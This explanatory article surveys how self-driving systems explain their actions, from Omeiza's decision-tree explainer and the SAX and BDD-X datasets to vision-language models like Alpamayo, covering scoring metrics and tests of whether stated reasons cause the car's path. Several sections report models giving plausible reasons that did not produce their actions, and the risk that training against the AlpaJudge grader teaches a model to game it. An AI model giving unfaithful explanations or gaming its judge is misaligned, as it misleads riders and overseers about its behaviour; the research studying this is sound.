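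In the invented scene, the most obvious rule is that the car may go on a green light. An explainer that always cited a rule could cite one that gave the car no reason to stop.

### How the Omeiza explainer works

The explainer uses decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the light is red. Each answer leads to another test or, at the end, to a predicted action. Decision trees are useful for explanation because anyone can read the tests that led to the result.

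Omeiza's thesis describes the original model, a "random forest", which takes a vote among many decision trees. He trained and tested it on 2,755 records from a human-driven car in London. Each record has five inputs: what is in the car's own lane, what is in the oncoming lane, what is in the neighbouring lane going the same way, the state of the traffic light, and the car's planned next action. The forest uses these to predict whether the car will stop, move, change lane to the left or change lane to the right. It was right 75% of the time on records not used in training.

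The forest learns to predict what the car does but does not drive it, so the factors that lead it to predict a stop may differ from those that lead the planner to stop. Omeiza therefore calls the results "approximate explanations" and does not guarantee that they are faithful.

The 2024 version runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, and works as follows:

1. **Choose a tree.** The explainer picks one tree to represent the forest. In the thesis, this is a tree that voted for the winning action and whose tests have the most in common with those of the other trees that did.
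2. **Predict the action.** The tree predicts what the car is doing.
3. **Check the prediction.** The explainer compares it with what the car is doing in the simulator, and goes on only if they match.
4. **Trace the path.** It lists the tests that led to the prediction.
5. **Score the attributes.** It calculates how much each input on that path contributed to the prediction.
6. **Apply a threshold.** It keeps the inputs that score high enough. The thesis keeps the highest-scoring one and any others within 50% of it.
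7. **Merge the tests.** If the path tested one input several times, it combines those tests into one. "Below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10".
8. **Fill a template.** It puts the result into a sentence such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

If the prediction is wrong, the path leads to the wrong action and explains nothing. The explainer then falls back on hand-written rules to choose what to mention, based on the simulator's perfect record of the scene. The sentence templates stay the same.

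The fallback prevents some absurd explanations, but a real car could not use it in this form because it has no perfect record of the street. The car could still detect a wrong prediction by checking it against the record of its own actions. The researchers also adjusted the wording and timing of some explanations before playing them to riders, so what riders heard was not entirely the algorithm's output.

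### The pedestrian scene, step by step

The same steps can produce an explanation for the invented scene, again with made-up numbers. The tree correctly predicts that the car will stop, so the explainer moves on to the scores.

The thesis calculates these with Tree SHAP, which measures how much the prediction changes when the tree receives an input, then averages that change over every combination of the other inputs. Suppose only the pedestrian and the green light affect the prediction here.

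| Inputs the tree receives | Predicted probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.90 |
| Green light | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Adding the pedestrian raises the probability by 0.60 without the green light and by 0.70 with it, so the pedestrian's score is the average, 0.65. Adding the green light lowers the probability by 0.15 without the pedestrian and by 0.05 with the pedestrian, so its score is −0.10. The two scores add up to 0.55, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.85.

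With a cut-off at half the top score, the sentence includes only the pedestrian. If the light had been red, it might have scored nearly as high, and the sentence would then have included both.

The tree needs numbers rather than words, so suppose 7 stands for "pedestrian crossing" and 8 for "cyclist crossing". The path through the tree tested whether the code for the car's own lane was below 50 and later whether it was below 10. The two tests merge into "below 10", and the template then produces "Stopping because pedestrian is crossing my lane."

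This is a reasonable answer for a rider who expected the car to keep going. But a cyclist would also have satisfied the merged test, so "pedestrian" is more specific than the condition that led to the prediction. "Someone is crossing" would match that condition better.

The explainer cannot answer some other questions a rider might ask. It can represent only one object per lane, so the pedestrian takes the place of the cyclist behind the car, who was a reason not to brake harder. Omeiza also left out static objects, so the tree gets no information about the parked van. The explainer therefore cannot tell a rider that the van kept the car from braking sooner by hiding the pedestrian.

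The same tree can produce a counterfactual. The thesis method looks for the nearest branch that ends in a different action and reverses the test where the two paths split. Here the result might be "The car would keep moving if nobody were crossing my lane." An engineer can forbid changes to some inputs, such as the car's own plan. Without this restriction, the method might produce the explanation that the car would have kept moving if it had planned to, which is true but unhelpful.

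Twenty licensed UK drivers judged the original explainer's explanations of 12 short clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of them rated the explanations for stopping as fully correct, compared with about two for changing lane to the right. The model had seen fewer lane changes in training, and the reason for a lane change may be further away or lie in the route. The gap is large, but three clips per action are too few to give exact figures.

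### When the class is wrong

Suppose the perception system scores the pedestrian as more likely to be a cyclist. The code changes from 7 to 8, which is still below 10, so the tree takes the same path and predicts the same stop. Only the noun in the explanation changes, so it reads "Stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane." The car has behaved correctly, but a rider who can see the pedestrian has a reason to doubt the car.

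Omeiza and colleagues put this mistake into their 2024 experiment, along with a car described as a van. They also had the explainer say that the car was moving because the traffic light was "switched off", although it was green. That error seems more serious because it gives a strange reason for driving on, whereas calling a car a van leaves the reason intact.

Vague wording hides a classification error only if the right and wrong classes share the same word. The abstract setting would not reliably hide the mistake of classifying a pedestrian as a cyclist, because its rules turn a pedestrian into a "road user" but a cyclist into a "vehicle". The rider would hear that a vehicle was crossing when they could see a person on foot.

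A worse misclassification could trigger the fallback. If the perception system classified the pedestrian as a harmless plastic bag but the emergency braking stopped the car anyway, the tree would probably predict "move". The hand-written rules would then use the simulator's data, which would include the pedestrian, to produce a sentence that correctly described the street. Neither the rider nor an investigator reading the sentence later would learn that the car had misidentified a person.

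### Putting doubt into words

The invented pedestrian scored 0.72 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "cyclist". "Probably a pedestrian" would be accurate but might worry a passenger over a distinction that hardly matters for braking. "Someone is crossing" covers both classes, so it has a 0.97 probability of being right. It is also how people talk, unlike "road user".

Omeiza's thesis attaches a measure of doubt to each explanation, but of a different kind. It takes the training examples that ended at the same point in the tree and calculates the entropy of their actions:

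*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of those examples with each action. *H* is 0 if all of them were stops, about 0.47 if 90% were stops and 10% were moves, and 1 if they were split evenly between the two. In Omeiza's tests, *H* ranged from 0 to 1.46.

This measures how mixed the examples were, not whether the object was a pedestrian. The tree could predict with certainty that the car would stop even when the perception system had not clearly identified what was in front of it. A low value also does not show that the stated reason is the true one. The number may help a developer find weak explanations, but the 2024 templates include no wording for it, and a rider is unlikely to want it read aloud.

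### One instructor in London

To decide what the sentences should look like, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, asked a driving instructor to drive around London and say aloud what he was thinking, a technique that British instructors call commentary driving. They then studied three hours of video, which included 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

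The instructor usually said what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, sometimes adding a road rule. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks. For each road user, he gave the type, what it was doing and where it was, as in "Got a bus pulling up on the left hand side". When there was a lot going on, he picked out the most relevant things. The explainer's templates copy this pattern.

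Some of what he said does not fit the templates. He said he was being cautious because his vehicle was large, and he said "he's live" about a parked car with its lights on, meaning it might pull out. "Parked car, lights on, may move" is a useful warning, but it depends on a guess about what another driver will do.

These drives became the SAX dataset, named after the Sense-Assess-eXplain project. It has 9.5 hours of London driving with the instructor's live commentary. Annotators marked the road users in the video and tagged the ones that had influenced the instructor, based partly on what he said. Software then turned the tags into standard sentences, such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane" (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023, *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*).

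The standard sentences for the 491 driving sequences in this part of the dataset use only 34 different words. The instructor's own speech was far richer. The small vocabulary makes the sentences easy to check and easy for a program to learn, but it excludes expressions such as "he's live".

### Thousands of guesses about other drivers

The other main source of human wording, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), is much larger. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced this set of over 26,000 annotations on 77 hours of video from human-driven cars, mostly in cities. Online crowd workers who knew US driving rules watched clips of about 40 seconds and imagined that they were driving instructors. In separate boxes, they typed what the driver was doing and why.

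Separate boxes helped the workers understand the task and kept scene descriptions apart from explanations. The explanations were more varied, with 1,668 different words in the training data compared with 906 for the descriptions. Using their own words also let the workers include details such as the school bus.

The main weakness of BDD-X is that the workers had to guess the drivers' reasons, because they had not driven the cars and could not ask the people who had. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons are observers' rationalisations, but argue that the scene often makes the reason clear. For example, a driver who stops at a red light is probably stopping because of the light.

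They also had two workers annotate each of 998 videos to check whether the workers agreed. In 165 cases, both described the action in identical words. For those videos, the two workers' reasons scored 201 on a measure of shared wording, compared with 137 when one of the reasons came from a different video with the same description. The workers were evidently responding to the particular scene. But two observers can agree on a reason and both be wrong, especially if the driver was reacting to something outside the camera's view.

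SAX is better evidence of why a driver acted, because the driver was speaking at the time. However, it has only one driver, and some of its tags still depend on annotators' judgement. BDD-X is better evidence of how ordinary people phrase explanations. Neither dataset records a self-driving car's reasons, so a program trained on them can learn to give explanations that sound plausible but don't match why the car acted.

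### What people say in each kind of scene

In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) used BDD-X to study how people's wording changes with the situation. They sorted 16,392 explanations, averaging about 14 words each, into 32 kinds of driving scenario, such as obeying a traffic light, following another vehicle or dealing with a pedestrian. Two OpenAI language models labelled each explanation, and a third settled any disagreement.

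The main reported accuracy of the labels, 91.45%, counts only explanations on which two human experts had independently agreed. Accuracy was 90% against one expert's labels and 80% against the other's. Where the experts had disagreed and settled on a label in a meeting, the models matched that label only 60% of the time. Many of these cases may have no single right label. For example, "The car moves over because a car is slowing in the left lane" is about both following traffic and changing lanes.

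Zadeh and colleagues then looked for words that were unusually common in each kind of scenario.

| Scenario | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | traffic, slowly, steady, speed |
| Traffic light | light, red, green, stopped |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian, crossing, crosswalk, walking |
| Rough road | bump, pothole, rough |
| Unclear signal or road user | unknown, reason, unclear |

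Part of this result is circular. The models had only the text, so they were likely to put an explanation that mentioned a pedestrian in the pedestrian category because of that word. But the lists do show what people leave out. The distinctive words for pedestrians describe who is there and what they are doing, and include no distances or probabilities.

The grammar is more useful to a designer. People built most explanations from a few patterns, usually the car and a verb, sometimes with a direction, place or reason. For turns and merges, they tended to say where the car was going, as in "The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green". For speed limits and road signs, they used shorter sentences about stopping or waiting. They used a single short clause when the car was avoiding a hazard, and longer sentences for planned manoeuvres such as overtaking.

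This suggests that a small set of templates could cover most driving, with short ones for sudden braking. It also suggests that the Omeiza templates, which always use "because", could sometimes give a purpose instead. One X-Blocks example, "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross", does this, and it sounds natural and is no longer than the causal version. Zadeh and colleagues showed how people write explanations, but they did not test any of these patterns on riders to see which ones people understand best.

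The data are also sparsest for some of the situations where explanations matter most. The explanations in BDD-X mainly concern traffic lights, speed limits and following other cars, and few concern road closures or altered traffic layouts. A designer writing an explanation for a robotaxi that had just driven into a closed section of Highway 101 would find few human examples to copy.

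## Generating explanations with vision-language models

Sentence templates like Omeiza's can only use words that an engineer has listed in advance. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images or video and produces text about them, could mention a school bus or a police officer waving cars through without anyone having written a rule for either. But its words don't come from a list of objects that an engineer could look up, so developers have to check afterwards whether its sentences are true.

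### From video to words

Researchers at Wayve built an early model of this kind for driving. Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, describe how it answers a question about a short video:

1. Software takes five frames from four seconds of front-camera video and squashes each one to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A vision network turns each frame into lists of numbers that represent what is in it. A second network condenses these and converts them into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text.
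3. Software joins the image tokens to the tokens of the prompt, which here is a question such as "Why is the car braking?"
4. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, adds one to the answer, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A token is often a whole word. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the words before it:

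*P*(answer) = *P*(word 1) × *P*(word 2 | word 1) × *P*(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Every factor also depends on the video and the prompt. Suppose the model has produced "The car is braking because a" for the invented scene, and the next word has a 0.70 probability of being "pedestrian" and a 0.20 probability of being "cyclist". If developers set the model to always pick the most likely word, it will produce "pedestrian". If they let it pick at random according to the probabilities, it will produce "cyclist" about one time in five for the same stop.

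The 0.70 is the probability of a word, which depends on what people usually write after "braking because a" as well as on the video. It therefore measures something different from the perception system's score of 0.72 for "pedestrian", although the numbers are similar. Marcu and colleagues showed how well a model can answer from language patterns alone. They trained a language model on their driving questions without any video, and their scoring method still marked 38.8% of its answers correct, compared with 60.8% for their full model with video.

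Training on driving data nearly doubled the full model's score from 33.6%. The data consist of about 420,000 questions and answers, many of which OpenAI's language models generated from short notes by people who had watched or driven the routes. Other developers train their models on BDD-X, which contains observers' guesses about why drivers acted as they did.

Shrinking the frames can erase a distant pedestrian. To address this, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniDrive*, add a second vision network that processes the latest frame at higher resolution. The model describes the main hazard and then gives the coordinates of a box around it, so a reader can check which object the text refers to. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with a human annotator's box by the total area the two boxes covered. For small objects, the average score was 31% with the second network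 and 12.4% without it. The full model averaged 83.7% for large objects, so its boxes are less reliable for small objects, which are harder to see.

### Models that write a reason and plan a path

Unlike UniDrive, which describes the road but doesn't drive, a vision-language-action model does both. The best-documented example is Alpamayo, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first version, which NVIDIA has since renamed Alpamayo 1. The model works through camera images, the car's recent motion, a piece of reasoning and a path, in that order, and each part depends on everything before it. NVIDIA calls the reasoning a "Chain of Causation" because it is supposed to link a driving decision to the things in the scene that caused it.

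Alpamayo 1 normally takes four frames from each of four cameras. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports 180 tokens per image, so the 16 images take up 2,880 of the 3,006 input tokens. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a short prompt tells the model that it is a driving assistant and asks for its reasoning first and then the path.

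A separate network called the action expert then produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a series of accelerations and curvatures. Software converts these into 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. In the invented scene, the text might be "Stop because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the parked van." The stop takes 3.75 seconds, so the first 37 positions would show the car slowing down and the rest would all be at the stopping point, 15 m ahead.

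The action expert has access to the language model's internal numbers for both the images and the reasoning. The path can therefore depend on something in the images that the text never mentions. Panda and colleagues warn that a convincing rationale doesn't show that the right object influenced the path.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticizes the explanations that earlier models were trained on. Many gave vague advice to be cautious, or superficial causes such as "sunny weather" and "wide roads". Others cited events that happened after the driving decision, because the person labelling the video had watched all of it. NVIDIA built its own training set, in which each piece of reasoning has to name a decision and its causes. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, with another AI model grading the reasoning. NVIDIA reports that this raised reasoning quality by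 45%, but an AI grader also produced that score, so it doesn't show that people would find the text 45% better.

Knowing the outcome seems to make explanations worse. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compared two sets of explanations by one model for the same 100 scenes. In one set, the model was given the car's recorded future path. In the other, it had to plan from the scene. Two annotators compared each pair and preferred the planned reasoning in 60.5% of their judgements and the reasoning based on the known path in 24%, with the rest tied. Yet when NVIDIA's largest Alpamayo model labels new training videos, it is given the car's real future path by default, which makes its labels closer to an observer's rationalisation than to a driver's account. Developers can instead use a path that the model has predicted itself.

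NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) together describe four versions for driving.

| Version | Released | Parameters | Intended use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | January 2026 | 10 billion | Development | Reasoning text with a path |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2026 | 10 billion | Development | Answers to questions, navigation instructions |
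| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Development | Views all round the car, boxes around the objects it mentions |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | In the car | Reasoning only when needed |

Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training. The larger models are mainly for teaching and checking smaller ones. Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run on a car's own computer, where it turns camera images into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a variant for walking robots and other machines, but Edge is still the newest version for cars.

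Edge saves time by skipping reasoning during routine driving. This makes sense for a driving model, but there may be no text to show a rider who asks about a routine moment. The moments a rider wants explained may also differ from those that trigger the model's reasoning.

### Scoring by shared words

Developers need a quick way to score thousands of generated sentences. The traditional method counts how many words each sentence shares with a reference sentence written by a person. If the reference is "a pedestrian is crossing" and the model outputs "a cyclist is crossing", three of the four words match, so the output scores 0.75 even though the most important word is wrong.

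Longer sentences make the problem worse. BLEU, one of the most common scores, counts matching single words and matching runs of two, three and four words. For each length, it calculates the share of the output's runs that appear in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and penalises outputs that are too short. The reference here is "The car is braking because a pedestrian is crossing."

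| Output | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The car is braking because a cyclist is crossing." | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.66 |
| "It is stopping for someone on foot." | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The false sentence scores 0.66 and the true one scores 0. UniDrive's BLEU score on its main test is 0.603. These scores are only loosely comparable because the texts differ, but a model can evidently score in this range while naming the wrong road user.

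Another common score, CIDEr, gives less weight to words that are frequent in the dataset, such as "the" and "is". But pedestrians are frequent in driving data too, so CIDEr might also give little weight to "pedestrian", the one word that matters here.

In tests by Marcu and colleagues, BLEU, which measures word overlap, mostly rewarded answers that sounded like the dataset. People who saw only one frame of each video scored 10.64 out of 100, below the Wayve model's 15.00, even though 81.8% of their answers were correct under a better scoring method, compared with 60.8% of the model's. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that had not learned the dataset's style, scored 6.30 on BLEU but got nearly as many answers right as the Wayve model.

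### Scoring with a judge model

The better method for scoring answers was Lingo-Judge, a small language model that Marcu and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. It takes the question, a person's answer and the tested model's answer, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is correct. Each of the 500 test questions has two human answers, so Lingo-Judge compares the model's answer with each and keeps the higher probability. An answer such as "It is stopping for someone on foot" can pass even if it shares almost no words with either human answer.

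People rated the answers of 17 models as a check on Lingo-Judge. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.835 for BLEU (1 would be perfect agreement). These correlations are based on each model's average score, in which mistakes on individual answers can cancel out. On individual answers, Lingo-Judge agreed with people 95% of the time.

Lingo-Judge has no access to the video, so it can only check an answer against what people wrote about the video. It is also unreliable when answers are in an unfamiliar style. For example, the model FUYU tended to give long, wrong answers, which Lingo-Judge scored at 45.4% and people scored at 17.7%.

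LingoQA is still in use three years later. Alpamayo 2 Super scores 79.2% on it, the highest of 37 models that NVIDIA compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 64.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 56%. People who watched the full clips scored 96.6%.

Developers have moved to newer methods for scoring explanations of driving decisions. One is to give a general-purpose AI model a marking scheme. The scheme in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for an explanation whose behaviour and causal reasoning fully match the reference, and 4 for one where the behaviour is right and the reasoning mostly matches. "The car is braking because a cyclist is crossing" would probably get a 4, which is not much better than BLEU for this mistake.

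The names of the scores can also be misleading. The marking scheme for DriveLMM-o1, a set of driving questions with human-written reasoning, includes a score called "Faithfulness-Step". As reproduced in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), it measures how closely the model's reasoning matches the human reference. A high score is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful in the sense of giving the reason that produced the car's action.

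The other approach is to train a model specifically to judge explanations, as NVIDIA did with AlpaJudge. One version compares an explanation with a human reference, and another works without one. In NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), entrants submit up to six explanations for each of 260 moments in rare or difficult scenes, such as work zones and emergencies. AlpaJudge scores each explanation from 0 to 1 against a reference that the entrants can't see, and the ranking uses only the first explanation for each moment. In October 2026 the organisers removed 15 video clips because human annotations of them were available elsewhere.

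On NVIDIA's benchmark for explaining rare scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super, a model built for driving, scored 0.433 in August 2026, behind OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502. Alpamayo 2 Super leads NVIDIA's published LingoQA comparison, but that comparison doesn't include a score for GPT-5.5, so the model's rankings on the two benchmarks may differ only because it was compared with different models.

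NVIDIA calibrated AlpaJudge against human judgement, but also used it to choose training examples for Alpamayo 2 Edge and to reward the model during training. A model rewarded by a judge may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. A high AlpaJudge score is therefore weaker evidence of quality for Edge than for a model trained without AlpaJudge, and developers should also have people or a different judge check Edge's text.

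Some researchers do make such checks. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) had three specialists score answers without knowing which model had written them, and concluded that its AI judge could reliably replace the specialists in large tests. The check was small, and it supports using the judge only for the criteria that the specialists also used. Those criteria included physical plausibility and avoiding invented content, but not whether a person without training could follow the answer.

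### What 25 drivers preferred

Gao and colleagues also had people compare explanations. They advertised on campus and recruited 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32, with at least two years' driving experience. The participants looked at 30 difficult scenes, each with two explanations side by side, one from UniDrive and one from an older model, Video-LLaMA, and chose the better one on three criteria.

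| Criterion | Preferred UniDrive | Preferred Video-LLaMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| More accurate about the scene | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| More trusted in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

The drivers clearly preferred one text over another, but the study didn't measure comprehension, because nobody had to identify the hazard after reading or predict what a car would do next. Experienced drivers also know why a parked car or a pedestrian near the kerb matters, so they can fill in what an explanation leaves out. A rider who has never driven may not be able to. UniDrive's text also describes a hazard and recommends an action, which is information a driver needs more than a rider does.

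Video-LLaMA was also a fairly weak competitor. On the automatic tests, it was much worse than UniDrive at locating hazards, and it sometimes named the wrong vehicle. Gao and colleagues argue that participants were responding to more than fluent writing, because UniDrive identifies the hazard and gives a reason that people can check. They may be right, but the explanations differed in both wording and content, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. In at least 5% of the comparisons, people trusted UniDrive's explanation more without judging it more accurate.

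### Typical errors

Generated explanations have a few recurring errors. The model may invent an object, get a detail of a real one wrong, or give a reason so generic that it would fit almost any street. It may also describe an object correctly but wrongly give it as the reason for the car's action.

Gao and colleagues measured some of these problems by asking UniDrive questions about nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore that UniDrive had not been trained on. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models for thin reasoning by asking them causal questions about driving and having two AI judges score their reasoning from 0 to 2.

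| Error | Example in the invented scene | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or missed object | "A dog is running across the road." | UniDrive: 23.1% of answers about whether an object was present were wrong |
| Wrong attribute | "The traffic light is red." | UniDrive: 17.7% of answers about things like the colour of a light were wrong |
| Wrong reason | "The car is braking because the van is pulling out." | UniDrive: 36.4% of answers to questions such as why a car ahead was braking were wrong |
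| Generic or empty reason | "The car is slowing down to stay safe." | *CausalDriveBench*: average reasoning score of 0.91 out of 2 |

The first rate counts inventing a stroller and missing a real one as the same error, although they matter differently to someone reading an explanation. The questions in that group are also easy to guess, since a question like "Is there a stroller on the sidewalk?" has only two possible answers. A model that guessed would be right about half the time if yes and no were equally common. Video-LLaMA did worse on all three kinds of question, and 45.5% of its answers about reasons were wrong.

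Attributes often depend on movement. When Marcu and colleagues limited people to a single frame, typical mistakes included taking parked cars for traffic and missing a change of lights. Vehicle types are hard to identify, even for the people scoring the answers. Gao and colleagues describe the hazard in one example scene as a white hatchback, then credit UniDrive with correctly identifying a white van.

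Generic reasons are harder to catch because they are rarely false. In *CausalDriveBench*, the driving model Orion answered 57.25% of questions correctly, above the average of 52.51%, but got the lowest reasoning score of all the models, 0.19 out of 2. A test that scored only the answers would have ranked it among the better models. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* tells its annotators to score an explanation 0 for specificity if it could apply to unrelated scenes, as "The car is slowing down to stay safe" could.

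One of UniDrive's published failures resembles the invented scene. A pedestrian was walking in the car's lane, and a large dark vehicle was parked at the side of the road. The human annotation said to brake and yield to the pedestrian. UniDrive put its box around the parked vehicle, described it and recommended passing. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model tends to select large, nearby objects. A check for invented objects would not have flagged the description, because the parked vehicle was real.

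## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

To find out whether the stated reason is the real one, engineers have to compare the explanation with the software's decision, or change something and see whether the decision changes too. They won't find out by reading the explanation or watching the video.

A model's design can make its explanations unfaithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, points out that some of them produce a text and a path from the same image data without using the text to produce the path. In the invented scene, such a model could write "braking because a pedestrian stepped out" and plan a stop. Both outputs would be right, but the model would have planned the same stop if its text had given the van as the reason.

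Other models do use the text as an input when planning the path, but they can learn to make little use of it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares driving models trained with and without certain kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while leaving out the car's own motion and route lowered the scores sharply. So a model can plan well without reasoning in words. Finding out whether a particular model acts on the reason it writes still requires testing that model.

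| Check | What an engineer does in the invented scene | What should happen if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited cause | Erases the pedestrian from the camera images | The car no longer plans to stop |
| Change the text | Replaces the stated reason with "the road is clear" | The car no longer plans to stop |
| Build the reasons in | Makes the planner rank paths using only scores for concepts such as "pedestrian" | The scores on display are the ones that decided the path |

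### Explanations tied to the controller's attention

In 2018, Kim and colleagues, who collected the BDD-X explanations, distinguished between two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation draws on the internal state of the network that drives the car. A rationalisation justifies the network's output after the fact. They thought rationalisations might help people accept a self-driving car but would be less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

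They built a system for each kind. Their controller, a network that set acceleration and steering from dashcam video, divided each image into 240 regions and gave each region an attention weight α. The weights added up to 1, and the controller used them to combine the regions' features *x*:

*y* = α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + … + α₂₄₀*x*₂₄₀

A region with a weight of zero adds nothing to this sum, but a region with a high weight may or may not affect the driving.

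A second network wrote the explanations, using attention weights of its own. To make these introspective, the researchers trained it with a penalty for attending to different regions from the controller:

penalty = Σ α(controller) × [log α(controller) − log α(explainer)]

If the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the pedestrian and 0.2 on the van, and the explainer does the reverse, the penalty is 0.83. It is 0 when the weights match. To produce rationalisations, the researchers trained the same network without the penalty. In one video, the controller was attending to the vehicle ahead. The network trained with the penalty produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the one trained without it produced "because it's turning to the right".

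People then judged the explanations for 250 stretches of video. At least two of three judges accepted 165 of the explanations from the network with the penalty and 160 of the rationalisations. A third version, which used the controller's attention weights directly, had the closest link to the controller but the fewest accepted explanations, at 156. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where something important might be, such as a stop sign, and that this leads the explainer to make mistakes.

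These differences amount to only a few clips. They also don't measure faithfulness, since the judges couldn't know what had caused the controller's actions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some regions with high attention may have no effect on the driving. Aligning attention makes an explanation more likely to mention the right part of the street, but it can't confirm that the stated reason is the real one.

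### Comparing the text with the path

When a model outputs both a reason and a path, the easiest check is whether they match. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) took scenes in which a model's text stated a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. It tested AutoVLA, a research model that generates its path as a continuation of its text, and two versions of Alpamayo.

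| Model | Test scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo 1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

On these figures, a coin toss would predict Alpamayo's direction about as well as its own text. But the endpoint of a path can be misleading on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's text described a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the line the car had been pointing along, and a count based on endpoints would treat this as a contradiction. Measured from the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as the text described.

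This problem probably affects Alpamayo more than AutoVLA. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were full turns rather than small nudges. Alpamayo's true contradiction rate is therefore probably lower than the table shows.

Yu and colleagues compared text and path by hand, taking the shape of the road into account. They collected 150 pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through computer reconstructions of real streets. They first checked whether each text was reliable, meaning true to the scene, coherent and proposing a safe manoeuvre. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they contained claims that the images didn't support. In one, the stated reason for keeping a distance was a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. The texts were reliable in 40 of 52 cases about following another vehicle, but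 in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch was also a warning sign. The researchers then had AI models look for mismatches. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 18 of the 26 and raised 15 false alarms when given only the path's coordinates. When given the path's position relative to the lane, it found 21 and raised 4 false alarms. A company could run a check like this on a large number of drives if it had detailed maps.

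Training can make a model's stated reasoning match the car's path less well. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that when developers rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasoning, the reasoning scored higher but matched the path less often. NVIDIA therefore also rewarded agreement between the two. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* compares Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

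But the text could match the path perfectly without having caused it. A model could respond to a red light by planning a stop and, separately, producing the words "red light". To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to change the text and check whether the path changes too.

### Changing the text and keeping the scene

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's text with their own in the CARLA driving simulator. They kept the images and everything else the same, then compared the new path with the original. As a control, they took out the model's text and put the same text back, which changed nothing.

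One of their models was ORION, whose text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did in most of the scenarios. The researchers took a text ORION produced while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road.

| Text inserted | Steps at which ORION planned to travel less far | Average change in distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The text from a moment of braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
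| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts" over and over | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affects its path, but the meaning of the text seems to have little effect. The text and the driving agree because both respond to the same images. If ORION braked at a red light and produced a sentence about the light, the sentence would be plausible and match the action, but it would not be the reason for it.

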